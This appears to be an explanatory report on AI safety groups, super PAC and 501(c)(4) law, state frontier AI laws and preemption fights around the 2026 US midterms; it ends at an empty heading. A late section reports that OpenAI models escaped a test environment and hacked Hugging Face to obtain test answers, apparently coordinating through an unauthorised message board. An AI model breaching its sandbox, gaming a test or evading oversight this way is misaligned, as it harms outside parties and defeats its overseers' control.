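# Guardrails Action's October 2026 letter: AI safety demands to US candidates

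## How US campaign groups work and what AI law existed in 2026

On 7 October 2026, the news site Semafor reported that Guardrails Action, a progressive coalition, had written to American politicians about artificial intelligence. Four weeks before the midterm elections, the coalition warned of "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to AI safety regulation. An allied group, Guardrails Alliance, could legally spend all the money it raised to support or oppose candidates. How seriously politicians had to take the warning depended on what such groups could legally do in an election and how much AI law there was to defend or extend.

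Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. On 3 November 2026, voters filled all 435 voting seats in the House of Representatives, about a third of the 100 seats in the Senate, and many state offices. Democrats won control of both chambers from the Republicans. President Donald Trump, a Republican, was not on the ballot. A federal bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Until then, the old members keep their seats for the "lame-duck session", so a member who received a warning in October could still vote on an AI bill in December, even after losing.

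### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations

A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money to elect or defeat candidates. The law caps what an ordinary PAC may accept from a donor and give to a campaign. Super PACs, which date from 2010, have no cap on what they raise or spend. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*, which allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections; the later case *SpeechNow*; and action by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance.

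A super PAC may take any amount of money from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. A super PAC may explicitly tell voters to elect or reject a candidate, but it may not give money to federal candidates or parties. It must report its donors to the FEC, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a company gives to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, the public filing may list only the nonprofit.

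That nonprofit will often be a social welfare organisation, called a 501(c)(4) after the section of the tax code that exempts it from tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets such a group make lobbying its main activity, because seeking legislation can count as promoting social welfare. Campaigning for or against candidates does not count, but the group may do some as long as it is not its primary activity. It may owe tax on the money it spends on campaigning.

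Neither the Treasury nor the IRS has set a numerical limit on how much political campaign activity a 501(c)(4) may do. Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* reports that the IRS has in the past indicated a ceiling of 50 percent of the group's total activities, and that others suggest 30 or 40 percent. Within that share, a 501(c)(4) may pay for advertisements that urge a candidate's defeat, just as a super PAC may. An incorporated 501(c)(4) may not contribute to a candidate, and the Congressional Research Service (2010) notes that it would have to set up a separate PAC to do so.

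Tax law does not cap gifts to a 501(c)(4), and the donors can generally stay anonymous. According to PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s*, they can do so because these groups fall outside the FEC's standard definition of a political committee, and political committees must disclose their donors. The Treasury and the IRS have also stopped requiring these groups to list donors' names and addresses on tax documents, according to Ballotpedia. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment of Political* activity suggests that this relative anonymity may help explain why such groups have become much more active in campaigns.

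Campaigners often run both a nonprofit and a super PAC under nearly the same name, because each can do things the other cannot. The nonprofit can lobby all year and protect its donors' privacy. The super PAC can spend everything it has on elections, whereas the nonprofit would lose its tax status if it did the same. A shared name helps politicians connect the lobbying with the money behind it, but it also makes the two groups easy to confuse, and a demand from one is not automatically a demand from the other.

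Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, followed this pattern in the same election. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, but the AI developer Anthropic's gift to it is public because Anthropic announced it.

### Independent expenditures and coordination

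Super PACs influence elections through independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines one as spending on a message that openly calls for a particular candidate to win or lose, which is known as express advocacy. The payer must not have consulted any candidate, campaign or party about the message, or produced it because one of them suggested it.

Suppose a super PAC pays for a video about an imaginary representative, Jane Smith. The video shows her photograph, says she voted to block state AI laws, and ends with the words "Defeat Jane Smith on November 3". The word "defeat" next to her name or picture is enough to make this express advocacy. The video must carry a notice identifying the payer and stating that no candidate authorised it. The super PAC must report the cost to the FEC, in some cases within 24 or 48 hours, so outsiders can follow this spending during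 the campaign.

The video might have fallen outside the definition if it had ended with "Call Jane Smith and tell her to protect state AI laws". When a message has no explicit words such as "defeat", the FEC disregards its maker's intentions and asks whether a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or reject the candidate.

Now suppose the super PAC's staff had first asked the campaign manager of Smith's opponent which of her votes to attack, and had based the video on the answer. The FEC judges coordination by who paid, what the communication contains and what contact the payer had with the campaign. No formal agreement is necessary. This video would meet all three parts of the test, so its cost would count as a contribution to the opponent, which a super PAC may not make.

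The ban still lets groups put a lot of pressure on candidates. Under FEC rules, a candidate may answer a group's question about legislation or policy without this counting as coordination, provided the answer does not discuss the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs. Groups may also use whatever candidates have put on their websites or said in speeches. An organisation can therefore ask every candidate for a public commitment on AI, and a super PAC can spend for or against them based on their replies, without either step counting as coordination.

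### The state laws on frontier AI

No federal statute held developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to a safety standard. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Three states had gone further and passed laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names the legislators behind them: Wiener in California, Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York and Representative Daniel Didech in Illinois.

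The three laws work in mostly the same way. They apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", which, according to Latham & Watkins, means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Most complaints about AI, from deepfakes to lost jobs, fall outside that definition.

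California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), came first. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims, so that later policy can rest on better evidence. But Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI that year, an omission Wiener called a mistake.

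New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires similar frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and also requires large developers to file ownership details with the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments made the law milder. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

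The Illinois law, SB 315 or the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, repeats these duties and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required of frontier developers. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents, may not tie payment to the result, and must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it.

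The comparison by Latham & Watkins shows where the laws differ:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (registration); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
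| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only California's law was in force on election day. Accounts of the audit requirements differ slightly. Dougherty wrote that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but the law firm's provision-by-provision comparison is probably more reliable. California also adopted separate laws in 2026 that, according to the governor's office, set the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI technology (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

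Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, which helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. A company could follow a weak framework, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. Wisor wanted outside evaluators to assess the models themselves, including their risks and whether they are ready for release. The industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard to apply. Both complaints stem from the lack of an agreed test of what makes a frontier model safe enough.

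### Preemption

Congress could override much of this. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal ceiling displaces every state rule on the subject, including stricter ones, while a federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, a ceiling would override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, and a floor would leave them in place. Congress can also suspend state rules for a period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have done so for three years.

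Congress had so far refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them, and the Trump administration then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps that followed. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House released a framework in which it asked Congress for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

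None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. But pressure can still lead states to change their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law before any court had decided the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought over the original act.

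Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell the same model in every state and should not have to comply with fifty different sets of laws. Trump's order, as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Leading the Future, the largest network of AI industry super PACs, also supports preemption. Opponents reply that there are no federal protections to replace the state laws. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), Doris Matsui and dozens of other House Democrats called it "especially irresponsible" to stop states from regulating AI without such protections in place. They cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

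The complaint about fifty different rulebooks has less force for frontier models than for AI law as a whole, where states have written separate rules on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software. Only three states had frontier model laws, and all three used the same thresholds. Latham & Watkins told developers that a compliance programme built for California and New York would need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if the state finds it substantially equivalent.

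The disagreement is over how much a federal law would require of developers and whether it would override stricter state laws, not over whether to have one. Pritzker said at the signing of the Illinois bill that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". OpenAI, which supported the bill, told the state's senators that the federal government was well placed to lead. A candidate who promised in October 2026 to support "a national AI standard" could have meant a federal minimum that left the Illinois audit requirement in place or a federal law that ended it.

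## AI money enters the campaign and the Guardrails groups form, August 2025 to June 2026

In August 2025, more than a year before the midterms, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future with about $100 million, the first large sum put into the debate over a national AI standard. Public First formed to oppose it. Guardrails Alliance followed in June 2026, with far less money and a more openly partisan message.

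### Leading the Future

The network's first backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. Most of the money came from a few people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm's founders, gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The Brockmans had given $12.5 million each by the end of June 2026, together half of the $50 million they had committed, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

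By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public filings confirm only part of this, the $75.8 million in receipts that the main super PAC reported by 30 June. Nobody outside the network can check the total, because one affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

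Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker of technology money in politics, shows that Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. This lets the same few donors back candidates in both parties. The organisers modelled the structure on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and the two operations share a strategist. A Democratic voter in Manhattan who sees a Think Big advertisement cannot tell from the group's name that it is connected to the AI industry or that its donors also support Republicans.

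Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, said at the launch that they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation. The organisers' stated mission was to keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to the launch announcement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The network has since said that it supports federal regulation. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI, as quoted in Rozen's *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026).

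These positions are consistent, but they do not show how much the network's preferred federal law would require of developers. Its choice of opponents is better evidence. The network first targeted Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law built mainly on disclosure. If that law was too much for the network's donors, they would probably accept only light federal rules.

OpenAI says that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves. A spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future also denied receiving OpenAI money, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. But OpenAI acknowledged to Transformer that the super PAC's founders had consulted OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, while setting up the group. In May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the relationship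 at a company meeting, and some of them soon gave money to Leading the Future's opponents.

### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. By mid-2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, had ties to three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan and passes money on.

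Public First's priorities include more public visibility into AI companies and export controls on AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The group also opposes preemption of state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. It could therefore accept a national law that overrode state laws, and it disagrees with Leading the Future mainly about how strict that law would have to be.

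Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and the danger of systems acting against their users' intentions. It gave another $20 million in July, when it said that both gifts pay for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" (Anthropic, 2026).

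That restriction has limited practical effect, because a nonprofit whose education budget is covered can put other donors' money into campaigns. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

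On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not yet made its second gift (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). More than $60 million had therefore come from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify.

Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues more broadly that AI industry spending drowns out ordinary voters, whichever policy the donors prefer. It counts Anthropic's donations with those of Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as part of more than $180 million from a small group of AI companies, executives and investors.

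### The New York primary

The two networks first fought each other in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee usually wins. Bores, a state assembly member and former engineer, was one of the candidates.

By 19 February 2026, the industry side had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him.

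Public First spent much more than its rival. Stan puts its support for Bores at about $15 million, while Citation Needed's tracker counts $13.2 million. The lower figure is probably closer. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent against him leaves $13.2 million.

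Dream NYC, a super PAC, also spent about $2.48 million supporting Bores. Fearn reports that groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million on him in total. Outside spending in the race came to roughly $27 million.

Guardrails Alliance entered the race in its last week. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reports that the group had put $250,000 behind Bores when it launched and planned to buy advertising for him. Mission Local puts its eventual spending on him at nearly $300,000. That was less than 2 percent of what the safeguards side spent, and it was too small and too late to explain much about the result.

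Bores's own campaign ran an advertisement with the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, according to his family, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The advertisement focused on a danger that parents could recognise more easily than catastrophic risk, the only kind of harm that Bores's RAISE Act covers.

Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The side supporting Bores had spent more than twice as much as the side opposing him. Leading the Future had helped to keep a prominent author of AI legislation out of Congress, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Because the top two candidates both favoured AI safety, the result cannot show whether voters wanted stricter rules. Axios judged in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

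The race may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. A state legislator who sponsored an AI bill could now expect millions of dollars in attacks in a later run for Congress. A few days after the defeat, Carson tried to reassure legislators, promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

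### Guardrails Alliance

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance on 18 June 2026. Both had long careers in progressive politics. Thomas had co-founded the women's rights group UltraViolet, and Hunt-Hendrix had co-founded Solidaire and Way to Win, two networks of progressive donors. The Next Web, citing the New York Times, reported that the new super PAC's money came from tech employees, labour unions and parents. The group had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million during the election cycle.

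The super PAC's first filing reported $741,777 in receipts by 30 June, less than a sixth of the $5 million in the launch coverage, and nearly $400,000 left in cash. The rest of the $5 million may have been pledges, or money in an organisation that does not report to the FEC. Leading the Future's main super PAC had $31.5 million in cash on the same date, about eighty times as much.

Thomas wanted to build a "political home" for people who feared that AI companies opposed to regulation were trying to buy elections. "This is not about matching them dollar for dollar," she told the New York Times. The Next Web notes that tech workers had spent the year organising against contracts with the immigration agency ICE and against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix hoped to turn that discontent into votes.

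Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI* quotes TechCrunch's account of the launch, which says that Guardrails presents itself as a populist movement running on small donations. The early money does not quite fit that description, since more than a quarter of what the super PAC had reported by the end of June came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI who gave $200,000. He had worked on ways to reduce AI's harm to society and told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC.

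Six other current OpenAI employees contributed, and together the seven gave more than $215,000. The group had few large donors compared with its rivals, but one wealthy researcher could still supply a substantial part of its budget. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people with the best view of current risks and capabilities were worried about where the technology was going. A super PAC could quote such people against their own company's president. Revanur also found it reassuring that OpenAI's staff evidently felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

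Axios describes Guardrails Alliance's aims as strong AI safety regulation, workers' rights and resistance to what the group sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. This programme is broader and more partisan than Public First's. In a New York Times interview quoted by Blavity, Thomas said that people could still "stop this autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". A Republican who favoured audits of AI developers could accept help from Public First's Republican arm without much embarrassment, but would find help from Guardrails Alliance harder to explain to Republican voters.

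### Guardrails Action

*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), the Semafor report on the October letter, names Guardrails Action as the sender. The group's legal form, leaders, members and formal relationship to Guardrails Alliance are unclear from the sources.

Guardrails Action and the super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, appear to be closely connected. They share most of a name, and American campaigners often put "Action" in the name of a 501(c)(4), as Public First did. They also made news on the same days, which two unconnected groups would be unlikely to do by accident. Guardrails Action signed a letter to Congress on 18 June, the day the super PAC launched. On 7 October, Semafor published its exclusive on the coalition's letter seven minutes before Axios published Curi's *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026), an exclusive on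 the super PAC's next round of advertising.

Guardrails Action is most likely either the advocacy side of the same operation or a coalition that Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix helped assemble, though nothing directly confirms either possibility. The difference affects how to read the October warning. If the coalition is a 501(c)(4), elections can be only a secondary part of its work. If it is an informal alliance of existing groups, its power to punish a candidate depends on how those groups use their own members and money. In either case, the coalition cannot automatically draw on the super PAC's funds.

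The letter of 18 June contains the coalition's earliest known public position. The advocacy group Demand Progress organised it, and more than 130 organisations signed, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* lists Guardrails Action among the signatories, along with Common Cause, Public Citizen, parents' groups, musicians' associations and large unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers. By signing, Guardrails Action accepted the letter's arguments, though Demand Progress may have written them.

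The signatories asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to reject the House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which contained the three-year preemption. They approved of some of the draft, including transparency requirements for the largest developers and a federal role in setting rules for audits, but argued that Congress could pass those measures without stopping the states from acting. They also objected that nothing in the draft would force a company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market.

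Much of the letter responds to the bill's supporters' assurance that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, though not how they develop it. The signatories replied that the two are hard to separate. For example, a state law forbidding AI systems to help users build a biological weapon would regulate what the product does, but a company would have to change the model's training to comply. The company could then argue in court that the state was regulating development.

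A company could also add a filter after training to block dangerous answers. The signatories anticipated this and said that AI companies' own safety frameworks treat such filters as only a thin last line of defence. Their argument is weaker for rules about users, such as a limit on how employers may use hiring software, because these need not require any change to the model. But the signatories did not have to show that every state law would be struck down. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case that the company could prolong for years, even if the state would eventually win.

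They were less convincing when they dismissed the fear of conflicting state laws. They wrote that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized". That fairly describes the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois, but the same letter lists state laws on self-driving cars, AI imitations of performers and the labelling of AI content, which differ much more from one another.

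The June letter asked congressional leaders and committee heads to reject one bill, but its signatories did not oppose national legislation. "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," they wrote. Guardrails Action had therefore endorsed a federal minimum and rejected a cap on state rules four months before it sent politicians its own letter. The June letter did not threaten anyone's re-election.

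## Earlier demands on candidates and Congress, February to September 2026

Between February and September 2026, before Guardrails Action sent its October letter, other groups sent candidates, members of Congress and the president a questionnaire, a pledge and several letters about AI. Some groups wanted tests of the most capable models, and others wanted politicians to reject the AI industry's support. None openly threatened to unseat politicians who refused.

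### Candidates' positions and the industry's money

Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, began with a questionnaire for candidates. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 13 February that the group would ask candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general for their positions on transparency, child protection and AI's effects on jobs. The questionnaire also covered national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state governments should divide responsibility for AI policy.

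The group demanded answers from candidates but no particular commitment. It told Axios that it wanted to find out candidates' views and make AI a standard campaign topic. It announced no penalty for a bad answer or for silence. But candidates could infer that an unwelcome answer was risky, because the group had ties to three super PACs and had just won Anthropic's backing, and Axios concluded that rival super PACs were getting ready to "reward, or punish, candidates".

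The network's first advertisements suggested which answers it liked. In Tennessee, Public First Action promoted two bills associated with the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws. In Nebraska, the network's Republican super PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts, who wanted to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. A progressive coalition would probably not have made either choice.

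In April the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, and 13 other organisations wrote to Democratic members of Congress whom Leading the Future had endorsed, asking them to disavow the endorsement. The signatories included children's safety, disability rights and AI safety groups. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) names five of the members: Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam. The signatories argued that Leading the Future had taken more than $50 million from Trump's allies at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, and that the preemption it wanted would ban state laws protecting children and workers.

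Members could easily have met this demand, but doing so would have changed little. A super PAC spends independently, so a member who disavowed Leading the Future could not stop it from buying advertisements, and would not have promised anything about preemption or model testing. The signatories threatened no consequences, though they presented the choice as one between the public and a "Trump-aligned industry", an accusation that could hurt a member in a Democratic primary. Gottheimer's answer mattered more than most because he co-chaired the House Democrats' new commission on AI policy.

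QuitGPT, which organised a ChatGPT boycott, also asked politicians in *Bleeding the Future* to pledge to reject Leading the Future. More than 50 grassroots organisations, including Indivisible and Sunrise, joined it. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called on Democrats to refuse all super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Democrats who did so would also have to turn away Public First and Guardrails Alliance.

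On 18 May, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for much stricter regulation than any state had adopted. In a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, they urged him to require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that the signatories included Steve Bannon, an official in Trump's first administration, and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. The signatories wanted the government to treat such systems as seriously as nuclear technology and aviation, because the systems could soon help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

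Government approval is a much stronger requirement than testing, because a company that only has to test a model may release it despite an alarming result, while one that needs approval must wait until an official agrees. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires approval, and Axios reported that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from it. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June fell well short of the request. Trump was not on the ballot, and in the passages that Axios quoted, the signatories praised his leadership and made no threats.

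More groups wrote to Congress over the summer. Demand Progress announced in June that more than 130 groups opposed the House preemption bill. In July, civil society organisations wrote to the House Democrats' AI commission in a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2026). They wanted companies to be legally liable when their systems have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. They also wanted no preemption, and retraining for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. These demands had little in common with those of Trump's allies. A candidate could promise to make companies liable for biased hiring software without taking a position on whether the government should test AI models on bioweapons.

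### The AI Pact

By late August, more than 15 candidates had signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises about AI and the data centres that run it, according to Molly Taft's report for WIRED, *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers and AI Safety* (2026). The pact grew out of the Political Integrity Project, which opposes money in politics and has a similar pledge on that subject. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, told Taft that he and his co-founders had developed the promises through contacts with AI safety groups and other political organisations. A progressive political action committee paid for the project, and Lobo-Lewis said no AI safety group or technology company was funding it directly.

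Signers promise to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models and to support an AI dividend, a payment that would give workers a share of the gains from AI. They also promise to ensure that consumers and companies can sue over harm that models cause. On data centres, they promise to support bans on "tax breaks, backroom deals, and excessive energy usage". The founders deliberately left out a moratorium on construction. Several labour unions had recently reaffirmed their support for building data centres, and Lobo-Lewis wanted a "floor" that candidates close to the unions could accept.

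All but one of the signers were Democrats, although Lobo-Lewis said that Republicans would be welcome. The exception was Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Public First's Republican super PAC had supported his opponent, Ricketts, in February. Two campaigns for stronger AI rules were therefore aligned with opposing candidates, so a Nebraskan who wanted stricter rules would have learned little from safety advocates' support for either one.

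Taft's report mentions no penalty for candidates who declined to sign. A pledge like this has most of its effect after the election, when journalists and opponents can quote it against a member who breaks it. But it would be hard to show that a member had broken a promise to support "mandatory safety reviews", because the signer has not said who would carry out the reviews, what standard would apply or whether a company could release a model that failed.

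### Rogue agents and a resignation

The safety groups' warnings became harder to dismiss as hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

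On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not want companies to slow down yet. Their main fear was that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. An outside body would have to check that everyone followed the same rules.

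By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies' systems (Rozen and Holland, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*). Senator Scott Wiener's office cited new reports that the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before compromising Hugging Face. Wiener, Bores and Didech, the legislators behind the three state laws, asked the companies for an independently verified agreement to hold back the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up.

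In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier departures from AI companies or mass statements over safety since 2023. This time, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon.

Another article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that Coxon had proposed no new legislation and had not described in any depth how Anthropic studies its models. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that public anxiety would produce "terrible policy".

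His resignation was nevertheless the main reason for negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill, according to a Semafor report cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to publish details of its voluntary safety framework, which it had outlined to only a handful of technology companies.

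Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said that he was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Democrats saw an opportunity, and Senator Jon Ossoff, who was seeking re-election in Georgia, said that a capable president would send inspectors into AI laboratories, demand legislation and pursue an international treaty. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. By October, Democrats like these would have risked little by making a general promise to regulate AI, so only a specific demand would have tested them.

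### The letter to the Senate

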